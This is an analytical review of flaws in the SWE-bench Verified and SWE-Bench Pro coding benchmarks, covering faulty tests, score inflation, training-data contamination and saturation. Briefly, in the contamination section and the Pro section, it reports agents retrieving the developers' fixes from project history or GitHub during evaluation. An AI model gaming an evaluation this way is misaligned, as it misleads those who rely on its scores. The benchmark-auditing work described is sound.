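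Checking patches by reading them can also lead to mistakes. The paper's example of an incorrect patch comes from a Django task that asks for a way to iterate over an ordered set in reverse. The paper says the system's patch is wrong because it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the reference patch reverses the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python gives only its keys in reverse order, so the patch appears to be correct by the paper's own description.

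| Study | Systems | How it looked for wrong patches | Average inflation on Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | SWE-agent with GPT-4 | Reading each patch against the reference | 5.0 points |
| Wang and colleagues | Three from around the start of 2025 | All developer tests, generated tests and inspection of a sample | 6.4 points |
| *UTBoost* | 45 from 2023 and 2024 | Generated tests and a repaired marking program | 0.8 points |
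| Yu and colleagues | The 30 leading ones of 2025 | Tests designed to catch deliberate mistakes | 14.6 points |

The UTBoost figure is best read as a minimum, because UTBoost finds only the faults that its generated tests happen to expose. The figure from Yu and colleagues may be too high, because it depends on how much a new test can fairly require.

### What counts as a correct patch

Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with a Django task about passing a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Patches from twenty-five systems skipped the conversion and still passed, because the original test uses a password that is already text. The new test uses a number as the password, and those patches fail it.

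The issue does not mention passwords that are numbers. By the standard OpenAI applied in its audit, a test that checks for unmentioned behaviour is faulty, so the 25 patches could be wrong patches that the old test accepted or correct patches that the new one rejects. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, offers a reasonable way to decide. It treats a behaviour as required if the issue states it, or if it follows from the issue together with the project's documented behaviour. The new test would then be fair if accepting such passwords is part of Django's documented behaviour, and unfair otherwise.

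Yu and colleagues inspected the strengthened tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks whose new tests demanded details specific to the reference patch, and corrected them. Leaving out the new tests for those 53 tasks entirely lowers the average inflation from 14.6 to 11.2 points. That is still well above the estimate from Wang and colleagues, but taking the undecided patches into account narrows the gap. Stricter tests accept fewer wrong patches but also reject some correct ones.

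### Fixes suggested in the issue

Aleithan and colleagues also excluded 82 of the 251 patches (33%) because the issue or its comments already contained the solution. With these and the patches that passed weak tests removed, the system's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97% on the full set and from 22.4% to 10% on Verified. Removing only the incorrect and incomplete patches would have left the Verified score at 17.4%, so more than half of that drop came from removing patches whose solutions had already been given.

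Brand and Denain disagree that tasks with a suggested fix in the bug report are flawed. Suggested fixes are common in open-source projects, and many projects ask for them in their bug report forms. In one sympy task that Brand and Denain describe, the suggestion differed slightly from the fix the developers adopted, so copying it would not have reproduced the developers' patch.

Their reply is right about the marking. If the suggestion works, a patch that follows it fixes the bug and should count as correct in the formula. But the score is then weaker evidence of skill, because copying a given line takes less skill than finding the cause of a bug.

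Aleithan and colleagues treat the issue's comments as part of what the model receives, but Brand and Denain list only the code and the issue's title and body. If SWE-agent received only those, solutions that appeared only in the comments could not have helped it, and the number of real leaks is lower than 82.

### What the errors do to rankings

Correcting the tests seems to change the leaderboard considerably. In the study by Yu and colleagues, all 30 systems changed rank, and the leader dropped to fifth. When Aggarwal and Hu counted the patches that passed their loosened tests, 28 of 30 systems changed rank, one by ten places. After the corrections in *UTBoost*, 11 of 45 systems changed rank, and Amazon's agent tied with devlo, an agent it had led by 0.8 points.

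But the number of changed ranks is a poor measure, because the leading systems are so close together. The 30 systems in Aggarwal and Hu's table each resolved between 353 and 396 tasks, so a gain of two or three tasks can move a system past several others. Yu and colleagues also applied the UTBoost tests to their own 30 systems, and 24 changed rank even though scores fell by only 0.7 points on average.

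A rank correlation is more informative, since it is 1 when the order of the systems stays the same and 0 when the new order is unrelated to the old. It is 0.82 for the strengthened tests of Yu and colleagues and about 0.87 for the loosened tests, calculated from the scores that Aggarwal and Hu list. Systems near the top mostly stay near the top. The three systems that Wang and colleagues examined kept their order throughout, even without the patches that behaved differently from the reference, although the gap between second and third place shrank from 7.2 points to 2.2.

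Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the scores of neighbouring systems in Verified's top ten differ by less than the tests' errors, and that correcting those errors reorders the systems no more than deleting a random sixth of each one's passes. The corrections therefore confirm that the original order of close neighbours meant little, and they don't reveal a true order among the leaders.

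Errors in the tests affect the level of the scores more than their broad order. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) cites an automated audit that found problems in over a quarter of tasks. The audit's filtering raised the average Verified score by 9.9%.

### Low scores and high scores

Putting the estimates from these studies into the formula shows how the two errors balance at different levels of ability. The leading systems of 2025 scored about 74% on average. If 11% of passing patches are wrong, as Wang and colleagues estimate, about 8 points of that score are undeserved. Yu and colleagues' estimate would make it 14.6 points. Over-strict tests reject correct patches worth between 5 and 9 points.

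If wrong patches account for 8 points and rejected correct ones for 9, then *r* is about 12% and *a* about 32%. The table uses this 12% for the two weaker groups of systems because nobody has counted their rejected correct patches. The last row follows from the noise ceiling.

| Systems | Score on Verified | Points from wrong patches | Points lost on correct patches | Tasks truly solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
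| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 22.4% | 5 | 2 | About 20% |
| The three studied by Wang and colleagues | 58.5% | 6 | 7 | About 59% |
| The 30 leading systems of 2025 | 74% | 8 to 15 | 5 to 9 | 64 to 75% |
| A system that is always right | 83.6% | 0 | 16.4 | 100% |

Test errors inflate the scores of weak systems, which produce few correct patches for the tests to reject and many wrong ones that the tests might accept. The 12% figure for over-strict tests is probably too high for SWE-agent, which mostly solved easy tasks, where such tests are rarer. A lower figure would make its score look even more inflated.

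Even so, the tests inflate a weak system's score only modestly, because they catch most of its mistakes. Claude 2 scored 4.4% on Verified, so the tests can't have accepted more than about one in twenty of its wrong patches. The table's figures imply that the share of wrong patches accepted rises from about 6% for SWE-agent to 16% for the three systems of early 2025 and 30% or more for the leading systems. These figures come from studies with different standards, but the rise is plausible. A weak system's failures include empty patches and edits to the wrong function, while a strong system is more likely to fix the reported case and miss a related one, which an incomplete test overlooks.

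For scores around 60 to 75%, the errors roughly cancel out under the more cautious estimate of wrong patches. Under the estimate from Yu and colleagues, the leading systems' scores were still about 6 to 10 points too high at the end of 2025. Either way, the tests' errors are too small to have produced the rise in scores. From SWE-agent to the leading systems of 2025, the score rose by about 51 points, and the share of tasks truly solved rose by somewhere between 44 and 55 points.

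The score of a nearly perfect system must understate its ability, unless something other than ability raises it. Such a system produces few wrong patches for weak tests to accept, but over-strict tests still reject some of its correct ones. The tasks it still fails are mostly those where a correct patch isn't enough. Aggarwal and Hu point out that to pass these tasks, a system must guess the unstated detail the test requires, work it out from the rest of the code, or remember it from training.

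## Models that have seen the answers in training

A model that remembers a detail from training can pass a test that it couldn't pass by skill alone. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because developers train models on large amounts of public code, and the benchmark's projects, issues, fixes and tests are all public. About half of Verified's tasks date from 2020 or earlier, and the set never changes. Brand and Denain think it is safe to assume that all current and future models have trained on these projects, the later changes to them, and the issues.

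A model can learn a fix without reading the pull request, because training collections usually include a recent copy of each project, which already contains the corrected code. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for Verified's fixes in copies of the projects from around the time each model's training data ends. They judged that GPT-4 had probably seen 368 of the 500 fixes and Claude 4 had probably seen 326. The number is lower for the newer model, presumably because developers have since rewritten some of the old fixes. Exposure therefore affected early scores as well as recent ones.

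Some agents also found the later fix in the project's stored history while working on a task, so evaluators changed the test environments to prevent this.

### What a model may remember

A model that recalls the patch itself can write the fix without diagnosing the bug, so the score counts memory as skill.

A model can also benefit from knowing a project's later history. For example, it may know from release notes that a later version of Django has an option with a certain name. It can then pass a hidden test that requires that name, even if the issue doesn't mention it. This can raise a score above the noise ceiling.

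A model may also just have learned from training where things are in the code and how the project names them. A developer who has worked on Django for years has the same advantage. In that case, the score is accurate for work on Django but too high as a forecast of how the model would do on a company's private code.

### How GPT-5 questioned three other models

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models. Some methods of detecting whether a model has seen the answers use the probabilities it assigns to each word, but *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out that these probabilities aren't available for most commercial models. The remaining option is to prompt the model to see what it has memorized.

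OpenAI automated the test for contamination in its February 2026 study. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, it used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns. GPT-5 had the task's ID, its description, the reference patch and the tests. It could change its approach after each answer and write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model recorded how much new information about the task appeared in each reply and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". In the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI then manually reviewed the strong examples it published, one for each model.

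The GPT-5.2 example is a Django bug in which the login code queries the database even when there is no username. GPT-5 gave it the task's ID and part of a sentence from the issue as a hint. GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and produced the condition `if username is None or password is None`, although the hint did not mention passwords. OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition two lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name, so its version would reject valid logins that supply the username under a name such as `email`.

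Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from astropy, an astronomy library, word for word, along with the four lines of code beneath it that the developers had deleted. However, those lines come from the old version of the file, which every system receives with the task, and GPT-5 had already said in its question what the fix did. The example shows a detailed memory of astropy's code more than a memory of the fix.

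Gemini 3 Flash gave the most striking answer: given only the task ID, it described a bug that let usernames end in a line break and wrote the patch for both affected classes, with the correct line numbers. Its version of the issue also includes the corrected pattern. If the real issue does too, a system working on the task can read the answer there, and remembering it from training would help little.

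These examples are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. They don't show how much of the benchmark each model has memorized, because OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks at each grade. A model that produces a fix under tailored questioning might not recall it during an ordinary run. The method turned up fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, so it doesn't seem to find strong contamination everywhere.

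*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often other models showed signs of recall. Human experts revealed each issue to the model piece by piece, from the general to the specific, without showing it any code, and checked whether its answers contained correct details they had not yet revealed. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled specific content from the patch or the tests. The lower figure is more informative because the higher one also counts naming the right file or function, which a model that knows the project might work out.

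### Solving tasks that should be nearly impossible

OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter's name and a guess that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was 4.1). This information about Django's later history gave the model the name that the tests required, though it had not recited the patch.

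If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks this way, those tasks added 6.2 points to its score. The actual gain is probably smaller, because a model can sometimes guess a name from a project's naming conventions, and OpenAI shows the reasoning for only one of the tasks. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to succeed on problems they have seen, but doesn't say how much more likely.

The leading score in Vals AI's tests, 97.0%, means that the model solved 485 tasks. Even if all its failures were among the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers found faulty, it still solved 67 of those. It is unlikely to have solved so many by luck. Either it had memorized the missing details or it was much better at inferring them than the engineers expected, and the score can't show which.

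### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only a project's name and the text of an issue. Each model had to name one file that needed changing, and its answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a file in the reference patch. OpenAI's o3 did best, answering correctly for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

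The researchers repeated the test on tasks the models were less likely to have seen. The averages below come from the scores in their charts. The last column leaves out issues that mention file paths or contain import statements, because these details can give the answer away.

| Tasks | o3 | Average of ten models | Average without such clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
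| Full set, outside Verified | 69% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Issues from seven other popular projects | 55% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised particular tasks and are also biased towards the benchmark's 12 projects. The averages support the second conclusion less well, because the models did no better on newer issues from those projects than on issues from other popular projects. The age of a task seems to matter more than which project it comes from. There is little sign that the models memorised SWE-bench Verified in particular, since they did nearly as well on the rest of the full set.

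A model can name the right file without remembering the fix. Someone who knows how Django is organised could guess that a bug in `ModelBackend.authenticate()` is in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. Such a guess may fail on newer issues because the developers have added or moved files since the model was trained.

In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) asked two Claude models to name every file that the developers had changed for each task. The models succeeded on 63 to 65% of Verified's tasks, but on only 12% of tasks from BeetleBox, another collection of bugs, and 8 to 19% of recent tasks from SWE-rebench.

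That comparison exaggerates the difference, because 86% of Verified's tasks require a model to name only one file. When one correct file was enough, the models scored 71 to 73% on Verified and 30 to 45% on the other sets. When they also received a list of the project's files, they did as well on SWE-rebench's January 2025 tasks (82 to 87%) as on Verified (82 to 84%), but still did worse on the other two sets. Much of their advantage on Verified therefore came from knowing which files exist, which an agent can find out with a single command.

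Reproducing the developers' exact code is stronger evidence of memorization. Liang and colleagues removed the functions that each fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the new code also appeared in the developers' version. For Claude 4 Opus, that share was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other popular projects.

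In another experiment, the researchers gave the models only the code before each change and had them continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed block exactly in 31.6% of Verified's tasks, compared with 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But some blocks are short enough to guess, and the researchers give no rate on unfamiliar tasks for comparison.

### Lower scores on newer tasks

Benchmarks that regularly add new tasks can stay ahead of a model's training data. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, introduced SWE-bench-Live, which started with 1,319 tasks from issues posted since January 2024 and which they planned to update every month. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, built a similar collection, and their leaderboard marks any result that includes tasks older than the model. Both teams ran the same systems on Verified and on their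 new tasks:

| System | Verified | New tasks | Verified score divided by new-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% | 19.25% (SWE-bench-Live) | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% (SWE-rebench) | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% (SWE-rebench) | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% (SWE-rebench) | 1.6 |

Both teams see these gaps as a possible sign of contamination. But systems in 2024 also scored about twice as high on Verified as on the full set, whose tasks are just as old and public. That gap came mostly from the human review. Nobody reviewed the new tasks in the same way, so one would expect a ratio of about two even if the models had memorised nothing.

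The new tasks are also larger. The average reference patch in SWE-bench-Live changes 103 lines across 3.3 files, compared with 14 lines across 1.25 files in Verified. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenHands solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but less than 10% of those whose fix changed at least three files or 100 lines.

Badertdinov and colleagues tried to replace the human review with a model trained on the Verified reviewers' labels. The model was right 79% of the time about whether an issue was clear, no better than giving every issue the more common label. It was right 67% of the time about whether the tests were fair. They acknowledge that some of their tasks may be impossible to solve from the issue alone.

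A fair control would use new issues from the same 12 projects, with the same human review and the same mix of patch sizes. SWE-bench-Live partly meets these conditions, because 216 of its tasks are from eight of the original projects. OpenHands solved 23.0% of those and 18.9% of the rest, a gap that chance could explain. The 23.0% is still far below OpenHands's 43.2% on Verified, so familiarity with the projects can't account for much of the drop. The remaining explanations are the difference in difficulty and any memory of the old tasks.

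Another check is whether a model does worse on tasks posted after its training data ends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's data ends in about November 2024, according to Prathifkumar and colleagues. Its success rate on SWE-bench-Live stayed roughly level from early 2024 to early 2025, apart from a slight, temporary dip at the end of 2024. This is evidence against a large benefit from ordinary exposure to tasks in training, although issues from 2024 had far less time to circulate than those in SWE-bench Verified. Brand and Denain mention a similar result from SWE-bench Multimodal, which includes images, where a model did better on issues from after its cutoff. They caution that the sample was small and that the newer issues may have been easier.

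Comparing the gap between two models across benchmarks largely cancels out differences in difficulty. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the December version by 4.5 points on Verified, but was 0.6 points behind it on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Badertdinov and colleagues suggest contamination may be the reason. But on SWE-rebench's January tasks, the newer version led by 2.6 points, about what one would expect on harder tasks. It might have seen those tasks in training, but each comparison covers only about a hundred tasks, too few to settle the question.

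### Disguised code

Chen and colleagues tried to make the same tasks unfamiliar. They reworded the issues, renamed files, functions and classes throughout each project, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behavior. Their software translated the agent's commands and finished patch back to the original names so that the usual hidden tests could grade the patch.

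| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

Gemini was scored only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its drop is probably larger than it would be on all 500. For the other models, changing the names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue didn't change the scores of the two GPT models and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points, so the models don't seem to depend much on recognising an issue's exact wording.

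Renaming can also make code harder to understand for someone who has never seen it. In the researchers' example, Django's `QuerySet`, which represents a set of database results, becomes `LedgerSuite`, a misleading name that lacks the original's clue to its purpose.

To check for this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is the right kind of control, but a drop in the same proportion as on Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could have masked. The step counts are clearer evidence. The disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more steps on Verified but only 8% more on the new tasks, as one would expect if the model was familiar with the Verified code but not the newer code.

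Most of the extra steps went into finding and reading code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with disguised names, but submitted the same patch both times. Familiarity with the original names shortened the agent's search but wasn't necessary to solve the task.

### How many points memory adds

A model that can recall a fix may not have needed to. Two of the three patches in OpenAI's published examples change only two lines each, and a leading model could probably have written them without having seen them. Having seen a fix also doesn't guarantee success. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that all ten leading submissions failed, even though the fixes were probably in the training data. In 16 of these tasks, the models could not find the right place to make the change.

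Wu and colleagues also recalculated scores after removing the tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen. The scores of the ten leading submissions fell by 4 to 8 percentage points. For example, OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet solved 70.4% of all 500 tasks, but only 62.1% of the 174 that remained.

But the remaining tasks are harder. Fixes estimated to take over an hour make up 15% of them, compared with 9% of Verified. If each system had solved the remaining tasks at its usual rate for their estimated length, its score would have fallen by roughly 3 points. Adjusting for this leaves a drop of about 2 to 5 points. That estimate could be too high if the remaining tasks are also harder than other tasks of the same estimated length, or too low if the models saw the remaining fixes in older copies of the code or in online discussions.

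These two studies come closest to measuring the effect in points, but neither isolates it. The disguise removes useful familiarity along with any memory of the fix, and Wu and colleagues compare different tasks. Measuring the effect directly would require training two otherwise identical models, only one of them on the tasks and their fixes. No published study appears to have done this with a leading model. Developers can also screen their own results. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe excluding from the main scores tasks that showed signs of memorisation.

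How much of the effect to subtract depends on what the score is for. Many programmers work with popular open-source code such as Django, and they benefit when a model has been trained on it. A company with private software doesn't get that benefit, so scores on disguised code are probably a better guide for such a company. Remembered fixes are of little use to either, because new bugs have no published answers.

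An effect of a few points, or even 14, can decide which of two leading models ranks first, but it is small compared with the rise in scores since 2023. The tasks that Wu and colleagues kept are the best check on that rise. GPT-4's best submission solved 17 of its 132 remaining tasks (13%), while TRAE, the leading agent of 2025, solved 130 of 174 (75%). The two groups of tasks are not identical, but this 62-point gain is slightly larger than the 56-point gain between the same two systems on all of Verified.

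## What a levelling-off in scores means

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI, which stopped using the benchmark that month, asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from faults in the tasks.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. No fixed percentage marks that point. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic called GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, saturated and planned to stop reporting it after Mythos 5 scored 94.1%. Anthropic kept SWE-bench Verified in the same card, although Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on it. The spread of scores may explain why Anthropic treated the two benchmarks differently. On GPQA, models from three companies scored between 91% and 95% by April, according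 to *Section 6*, a web summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. On Verified, the scores in the June card still ranged from 80.6% to 95.5%.

### A small gain close to the ceiling

In a common model of test results, the score follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises. If *s* is the score, *C* the highest score anyone can reach, *a* the system's ability and *d* the difficulty of the benchmark, then

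$$s = \frac{C}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{s}{C-s} = e^{a-d}$$

The second form is the score divided by the gap between it and the ceiling. Each equal step in ability multiplies this ratio by the same factor, but adds fewer and fewer points to the score as it nears the ceiling. With a ceiling of 83.6%, doubling the ratio five times takes the score from 41.8% to 55.7%, 66.9%, 74.3%, 78.7% and then 81.1%. The first doubling adds 13.9 points and the last adds 2.4, although the improvement in ability is the same.

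The meaning of the six-point rise on Verified therefore depends on which ceiling is assumed. In the table, 83.6% is the noise ceiling from OpenAI's audit, and 87.7% is a higher ceiling that allows for some lucky passes on the faulty tasks.

| Ceiling | Room left at 74.9% | Room left at 80.9% | Growth of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25.1 points | 19.1 points | 1.4-fold |
| 87.7% | 12.8 points | 6.8 points | 2.0-fold |
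| 83.6% | 8.7 points | 2.7 points | 3.5-fold |

Scores that barely rise can still reflect a lot of progress. If every task is fair, the models cut their failures by about a quarter in six months. If 83.6% is the highest achievable score, they cut their avoidable failures by more than two thirds.

The larger factor is sensitive to small changes in the score, though. Two more tasks solved at the end of the period would raise it from 3.5 to 4.1, and two fewer would lower it to 3.0. The starting score also covers only the 477 tasks on which GPT-5 was first tested. Using GPT-5's later score of 72.8% on all 500 tasks, the factors become 1.6 for a ceiling of 100% and 4.4 for a ceiling of 83.6%.

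### The jump to 93.9%

The flat stretch ended in April 2026, when Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. The table gives the developers' own scores and the number of tasks each model passed for every one it failed, which is the same ratio as before with the ceiling set at 100%.

| Date | Model | Verified | Passes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% (477 tasks) | 3.0 |
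| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 4.2 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 4.2 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 15.4 |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 21.2 |

Fable 5 scored 95.0%, below Mythos 5's 95.5%, because its safeguards route some requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5's score appears to be the highest on SWE-bench Verified that any developer had published by December 2026, though scores in Vals AI's outside tests had reached 97.0% by September.

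The jump surprised people who had thought the plateau was the highest score possible. One commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, had a method for converting Verified scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The estimate rose from 6 hours for Opus 4.6 to 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview. The commenter had never published the method because Verified seemed to saturate well below 100%, and without a known saturation point the horizons "could really be anything".

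### Why scores passed the estimated ceiling

At 95.5%, Mythos 5 must have passed about 60 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers found faulty, even if it failed no others.

It is plausible that the engineers counted some tasks as impossible by mistake, but not that they did so often enough to explain a score of 97.0%. Brand and Denain's estimate of 25 to 50 faulty tasks would put the ceiling between 90% and 95%, which is nearer to the observed scores but still below them. A system could reach 97.0% legitimately only if at most 15 tasks were impossible. The engineers would then have been wrong about at least 67 of the 82 tasks, despite the repeated checks behind that count.

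A second possibility is that stronger models work out the unstated details from the surrounding code. When OpenAI later audited another benchmark, it let its reviewing agents explore each project, because nearby code often supplies details that the issue leaves out.

Models can also memorize the details, as GPT-5.2 did with Django's `edit_only`. To screen Mythos Preview for this, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch was memorized, according to a web summary. The Claude model looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored overlap that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every task flagged for any of the models it compared. At its reference threshold, this removed 8 to 15% of the tasks and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On Verified, that lead was 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained.

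This is decent evidence that visible recall did not produce most of the jump. Mythos Preview's pass rate also hardly changed as the filter tightened, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If the model solved 470 of 500 tasks (94%) and the screen removed 60 that it had solved from memory, its score on the rest would be 410 out of 440, or 93.2%. The older models' scores fell as Anthropic let more of the suspicious tasks back in, which fits the idea that Mythos Preview had memorised some hard tasks that the others could not solve. The screen would also miss a model that knew from release notes that an option existed and then wrote its own code for it.

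Recall and inference together probably account for most of the excess, and an overcount for some of it, but the published evidence isn't enough to determine how much each contributed. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its findings without labels for the individual tasks. With those labels, anyone could check whether the faulty tasks that Mythos Preview passed were the ones Anthropic's screen flagged.

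### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's suggested replacement already existed. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, introduced a harder benchmark from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. It has 1,865 tasks in three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, for checking later whether models have become too fitted to the public part |
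| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases from startups | Private, but Scale AI publishes scores |

The open-source projects all use copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. The deterrent is legal, not technical, so a developer could still include the code. The startups' code is better protected because it was never public.

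Pro's tasks are also larger. The average reference patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, over seven times as many lines as in Verified. Every Pro task requires changing at least ten lines, while 161 of Verified's 500 fixes change only one or two. Pro also limits each project to about 100 tasks, so no single project dominates it the way Django dominates Verified.

To make these tasks fair, people rewrote the issues, listed requirements and, where needed, gave the names that the tests expect. One task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. Its requirements are that a new function must be called `stage_from_google_books` and that the program must skip a book if the search returns more than one match.

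When Deng and colleagues withheld these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. The additions describe the work as well as giving the names the tests require, so strict tests don't account for the whole drop. Still, the 2025 models seldom guessed everything the tests required in code they were less likely to have memorised. If later models pass Verified's faulty tasks by inferring unstated requirements, they have become much better at doing so.

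Deng and colleagues summarised the gap between the benchmarks as 23% on Pro against more than 70% on Verified. Much of that gap came from a $2 limit on spending per task in the runs that produced the 23% figure. In the paper's main results, which did not have that limit, GPT-5 scored 41.8% on Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7%, up from 17.6% with the limit. GPT-5 still scored about 33 points lower on Pro than on Verified, a large drop but smaller than the one in the summary.

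Scores on the startups' code were lower still, at 17.8% for Opus 4.1 and 15.7% for GPT-5. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of business software. Scores could also be lower because the models were trained on less of this code, and comparing the two parts can't separate these causes.

### From recommendation to retraction

OpenAI recommended Pro in February 2026, noting that no model it questioned could reproduce a complete reference patch from it word for word.

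The next day, an independent audit of 100 random Pro tasks, carried out with help from Claude, concluded that Pro was much worse than Verified. The most common fault was a test that barely checked the requested change. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an address. In another task, the project's developers had mistakenly made an "is not one of" rule behave exactly like "is one of". They later corrected it, but the benchmark uses the earlier tests, which fail any patch that gets the rule right.

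Scores on Pro were also hard to compare, as earlier scores had been. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro and ran every model in one scaffold. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* shows that this reversed the order of two models. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4% in the developers' own figures, but trailed it by 50.5% to 56.7% in the common scaffold. CAIS also found agents looking up the human fix in the project's stored history or on GitHub, and blocked both routes.

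The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports a score of 64.3% for Opus 4.7 in April, when Mythos Preview already had 77.8%. Mythos 5 reached 80.3% in June. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the 23.3% is GPT-5's score at medium effort under the $2 cap. At high effort and without the cap, GPT-5 scored 41.8% in the same paper. So about 18 of the 57 points, nearly a third, could have been gained at the start by paying for longer runs.

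OpenAI then audited Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious, based on the tasks, their tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In the first, AI agents explored each project, ran its tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This method classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

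The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the instructions for one faulty Open Library task specified one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

Weak tests don't lower the noise ceiling, and the two counts are closer when tasks with that fault are excluded. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the engineers' count falls to about 180 and the agents' to about 170, which puts Pro's ceiling between 75% and 77%.

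Mythos 5 had already passed that ceiling, so it must have solved at least 26 of the tasks that reviewers call broken. Pro shows fewer signs of memorisation than Verified, which makes it more likely that reviewers underestimate what a strong model can infer, or that some of these tasks are only difficult.

The 30% total could also be too low. OpenAI's reviewers examined only the flagged tasks, and a filter that relies partly on failed attempts tends to miss weak tests, because weak tests let incorrect solutions pass. The independent audit of randomly chosen tasks found weak tests more often than any other fault.

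OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. It named no successor and called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers rather than collected from project histories. Pro was still in use in August, when *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a model for scientific work, included it after changing the set-up so that agents could not find the answers in the project history.

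### Scores with an audit trail

Ganhotra concludes from both reversals that there should be "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He wants each published score to come with a second score for any cleaner subset, the results of human review, the unstated details that the tests require, the steps taken against leakage and the remaining uncertainty.

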